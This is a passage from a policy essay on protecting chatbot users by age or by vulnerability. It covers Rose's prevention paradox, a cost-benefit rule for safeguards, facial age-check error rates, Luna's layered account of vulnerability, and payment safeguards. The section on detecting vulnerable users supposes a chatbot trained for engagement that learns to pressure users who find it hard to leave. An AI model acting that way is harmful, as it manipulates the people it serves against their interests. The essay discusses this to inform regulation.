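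Protection at both ends of life can also leave out people at higher risk than some of those it covers. In this population, people aged 18 to 29 have a higher risk than those aged 60 to 74 (8% compared with 6%) because they use chatbots much more, so a policymaker who considered only susceptibility would miss the difference. Covering everyone under 30 and everyone aged 75 and over would include 370 people instead of 350 and reach 54% of the harms instead of 46%.

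The design also depends on a U-shaped pattern that nobody has established. Suppose exposure stays the same, but 12% of the people who encounter an attempt come to harm, whatever their age. Minors and people aged 60 and over would then suffer 25% of the harms while making up 35% of the population. Protecting a random 35% of people would cover more of those who would otherwise be harmed. A measure that halves everyone's risk would prevent half of the harm, whatever the age pattern.

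The good detector covers far fewer people than the other designs for each case it prevents, but it may not be possible to build. The Italian personality model, for instance, would identify individuals poorly. A chatbot company might do better because it has months of conversations instead of a questionnaire, but it might notice dependence only after some harm has occurred.

### Rose's argument

The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose explained in *Sick Individuals and Sick Populations* (1985) that protecting the people at highest risk can fail to prevent most cases, because many people at low risk can produce more cases than a few at high risk. In one of his examples, mothers aged 40 or older were much more likely to have a baby with Down's syndrome, but they accounted for only 13% of cases. Mothers under 30 had the lowest individual risk but accounted for half of cases, because they had so many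 more babies.

In the five-band example, people aged 30 to 59 likewise have the lowest risk per person but the most cases (18 of 62.4). None of the age-based rules in California, New York or China gives them extra protection.

Rose also described a drawback, the prevention paradox, in which a measure that greatly benefits a population may offer little to each person in it. Halving the risk of people aged 30 to 59 prevents nine cases among 450 people. The other 441 put up with the safeguard and get nothing from it. That hardly matters if the safeguard is a line of text saying that the chatbot is an AI, but it matters a lot if it is a three-day delay on every large payment.

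A simple rule captures the trade-off. Let r be a person's risk, e the proportion by which the safeguard reduces it, L the average loss when harm occurs, and c the cost of the safeguard to each person it covers, including time and annoyance. Covering someone is worthwhile if:

r × e × L > c

If the loss is £1,000 and a safeguard halves the risk, the safeguard prevents an expected loss of £60 per person for those aged 13 to 17, £40 for those aged 18 to 29 or 75 and over, £30 for those aged 60 to 74, and £20 for those aged 30 to 59. A label that costs each person the equivalent of 10p in attention is therefore worth giving to everyone. A security check that costs the equivalent of £35 in time and irritation is worth imposing only on people aged 13 to 29 or 75 and over.

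Severe losses can change the answer. If a harmed teenager loses £300 and a harmed person over 75 loses £10,000, the left side becomes £18 for the teenager and £400 for the older person. The £35 check is then financially worthwhile only for the older person. A teenager who becomes dependent on a companion chatbot may suffer in ways this calculation leaves out.

Targeting also makes more sense when risks differ greatly. In the example, the riskiest band has three times the risk of the safest. If the ratio were 30, a burdensome measure for the riskiest band could prevent many cases while affecting few people who were never in danger. Fraud losses may be closer to this, since a small minority of older American victims account for most of the money older people report losing. But those victims have more in common than their age, and most people of the same age lose nothing.

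These designs can work together. A country could require every chatbot to identify itself as an AI, add stricter default settings for minors, and keep payment delays for transfers that look suspicious. China's rules and British fraud reimbursement already combine general protection with extra measures for people who seem more at risk.

### Age checks

Any rule that treats age groups differently needs a way to find out how old people are. In California, operating systems will ask for a user's age when someone sets up an account and tell apps which of four brackets the user falls in: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. A chatbot used through a web browser may not receive this information. Eichen and Leong explain that draft regulations would let operators estimate these users' ages from a facial scan, check a government document, or use cryptography to confirm whether someone is a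 minor without revealing anything else. Asking users how old they are would not be enough under the draft.

Facial age estimates are often wrong near the cut-off. When the American standards agency NIST tested six programs in 2024, the best had an average error of about three years on visa photographs. If errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of four years, which gives a similar average, the software would judge 31% of 16-year-olds to be 18 or older.

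A company can be more cautious by admitting only people who look at least 21. This cuts the share of 16-year-olds who get through to 11%, but it also stops 60% of 20-year-olds and 16% of 25-year-olds. These adults must then show a document or accept a chatbot designed for children. Better software would reduce both kinds of error, but no threshold can eliminate one without increasing the other.

Age checks also reduce everyone's privacy, because adults have to prove that they are not children. Someone who wants to ask a chatbot about a medical problem may not want to scan their face first. Sending only an age bracket or using cryptographic proof reduces the loss of privacy. Operators in California can also avoid age checks by giving everyone the protections for children, but adults would then face time limits and lose the chatbot's memory, which they may not want.

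None of this helps to protect older people, because the signal puts 18-, 45- and 80-year-olds in the same bracket. A rule for people over 75 would need a new bracket, and older people might reasonably resent having to declare their age so that a chatbot can treat them as easier to fool.

### Paternalism towards older adults

That resentment points to the main objection to protecting older people as a group. Experiments with news headlines suggest that they judge false news at least as well as younger adults, and it is still unclear whether they fall for scams more often. In the five-band example, which is fairly pessimistic about old age, about 64 of the 70 people aged 75 and over come to no harm in a given year. Requiring all 70 to get a relative's approval for large payments would restrict those 64 in order to protect the other six.

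Such a rule could also discourage people from asking for help. Someone who already fears that her children will take over her finances has even more reason to hide a loss if the law treats her age as a sign of incompetence. And some older people lose money to their own relatives, who would be the wrong people to approve a payment.

Supporters of extra protection can reply that respect for autonomy does little to help a retired person who has lost her savings and has no wages to replace them. They can also choose milder measures, such as a delay or a call from the bank, which leave the final decision with the customer. American brokers must ask customers of all ages to name a trusted contact the firm can call about suspected exploitation, which lets people decide in advance who should help them. This works less well for the 80-year-old with the risky fund, who may have nobody to name.

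### Vulnerability as layers

In *Elucidating the Concept of Vulnerability* (2009), the philosopher Florencia Luna criticized research ethics guidelines that listed groups such as children, prisoners and the elderly as vulnerable. She objected that such labels treat vulnerability as a permanent feature of everyone in the group. In her view, a person has layers of vulnerability that come from particular circumstances, and a layer can disappear when the circumstances change. For instance, being a woman does not make someone vulnerable, but living in a country that denies women reproductive rights adds a layer, and poverty adds another.

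The 80-year-old has several layers of vulnerability: she lives alone, her husband has died, she can transfer her savings within minutes, and she has rarely used a chatbot. If a friend starts visiting every week, the layer that comes from living alone becomes thinner, although she is no younger. The 45-year-old has few layers now, but she would gain some if she divorced, lost her job and received a large payout in the same year, and an age limit would treat her the same before and after.

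Identifying a person's layers of vulnerability also helps in choosing safeguards, while the label "elderly" does not. A weekly visit might help with loneliness, a payment delay with the ease of moving money, and a short lesson with unfamiliarity.

*人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (董 and 汪, 2026) similarly argues that China's companion rules rely on a single criterion to identify vulnerable groups, and that regulators should also consider a user's mental state. The EU's guidelines are closer to Luna's view in some respects. They count temporary unemployment and heavy debt as possible sources of vulnerability, and they describe older people as vulnerable to scams only if they have reduced capacities or struggle with the technology. But they leave out loneliness, one of the layers that matter most for companion chatbots.

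Age has a big advantage over layers of vulnerability because it is easy to write into a law. A company can't know that a woman's husband has died unless she tells it or it analyses what she writes, so a rule that follows Luna's account closely could require more surveillance than a rule based on age.

### Detecting vulnerable users can help to exploit them

A system that can tell when a user is lonely, confused or short of money can use this information to protect her or to sell her something. The same vulnerability score could trigger a helpline number in one product and a loan advert in another. A company could also exploit vulnerable users without planning to. A chatbot trained to keep people talking might learn to put extra pressure to stay on users who find it hard to leave.

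The EU's ban would cover some of these cases. It applies to harmful effects as well as harmful aims, so a company could not defend itself by saying it never meant to exploit anyone. The maximum fine for breaking one of the Act's bans is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the same figure for the newest ban. But regulators would have to show that the chatbot exploited a vulnerability covered by the ban, which could be difficult if the decision came from a model nobody can fully interpret.

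Restricting what a company can store is a more direct protection. Adam's Law limits targeted advertising to children, requires independent audits and turns off a chatbot's long-term memory for children by default. Without long-term memory, a chatbot can't profile a child's weaknesses across conversations, but it also can't detect that the child has become more withdrawn over the past month. Lawmakers could reduce this conflict by letting companies record how long a child uses the chatbot without keeping what the child says.

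Simple triggers are less open to exploitation than psychological profiles. A rule that responds to two hours of continuous use or a transfer of £20,000 doesn't require anyone to estimate how lonely the user is. It will miss some people and bother others, but it would give a company little information it could use to exploit them.

### Safeguards for belief, attachment and payment

The best design also depends on how the harm happens. People of every age need protection from persuasion that works by changing beliefs, since chatbots persuade adults in general and nobody has shown reliably which age group they persuade most. Labels may not be enough. In the ebook experiment, a warning and "Sponsored" labels made no clear difference to how many people chose a promoted book, but far fewer people chose one when the chatbot had no instructions to promote it. Rules on what companies can instruct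 a chatbot to do may therefore protect people better than telling users to be careful, although a short training course also reduced persuasion in one experiment.

The case for protection triggered by signs of risk is stronger for attachment, because most users never become very dependent and those who do are not confined to one age group. Extra rules for minors are a reasonable precaution because there is little direct evidence about minors. But a rule that stops at 18 leaves out adults under 30, the American age group that most often uses chatbots for emotional support.

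The choice of sign also affects who gets help. China's two-hour reminder reaches people who talk for a long time without a break, but someone who opens the app for 20 minutes ten times a day would never see it. Asking users now and then whether they find it hard to stop might be more informative. Banning the manipulative goodbye messages on some companion apps for everyone would take almost nothing away from users, so there is no need to work out who is most susceptible to them.

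The case for giving older people extra protection is strongest at the point of payment, because their losses are larger and harder to recover. Even there, the size and unusualness of a transfer may be a better trigger than the customer's age. Pausing unusual transfers above some large sum would interrupt few payments but cover much of the money that people lose. It would also help people who doubt the story but send money out of fear, whom no chatbot label could protect. Age could still lower the threshold for intervening, as it does for American brokers.

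A bank's checks would not help the 80-year-old if the risky fund is legal. She would be paying a real company, so there would be no fraud to detect or reimburse. A rule to protect her would have to apply to the chatbot, for instance by requiring it to ask how much she can afford to lose before it recommends any investment. The same question would be useful to the 45-year-old and to the 16-year-old with £300.
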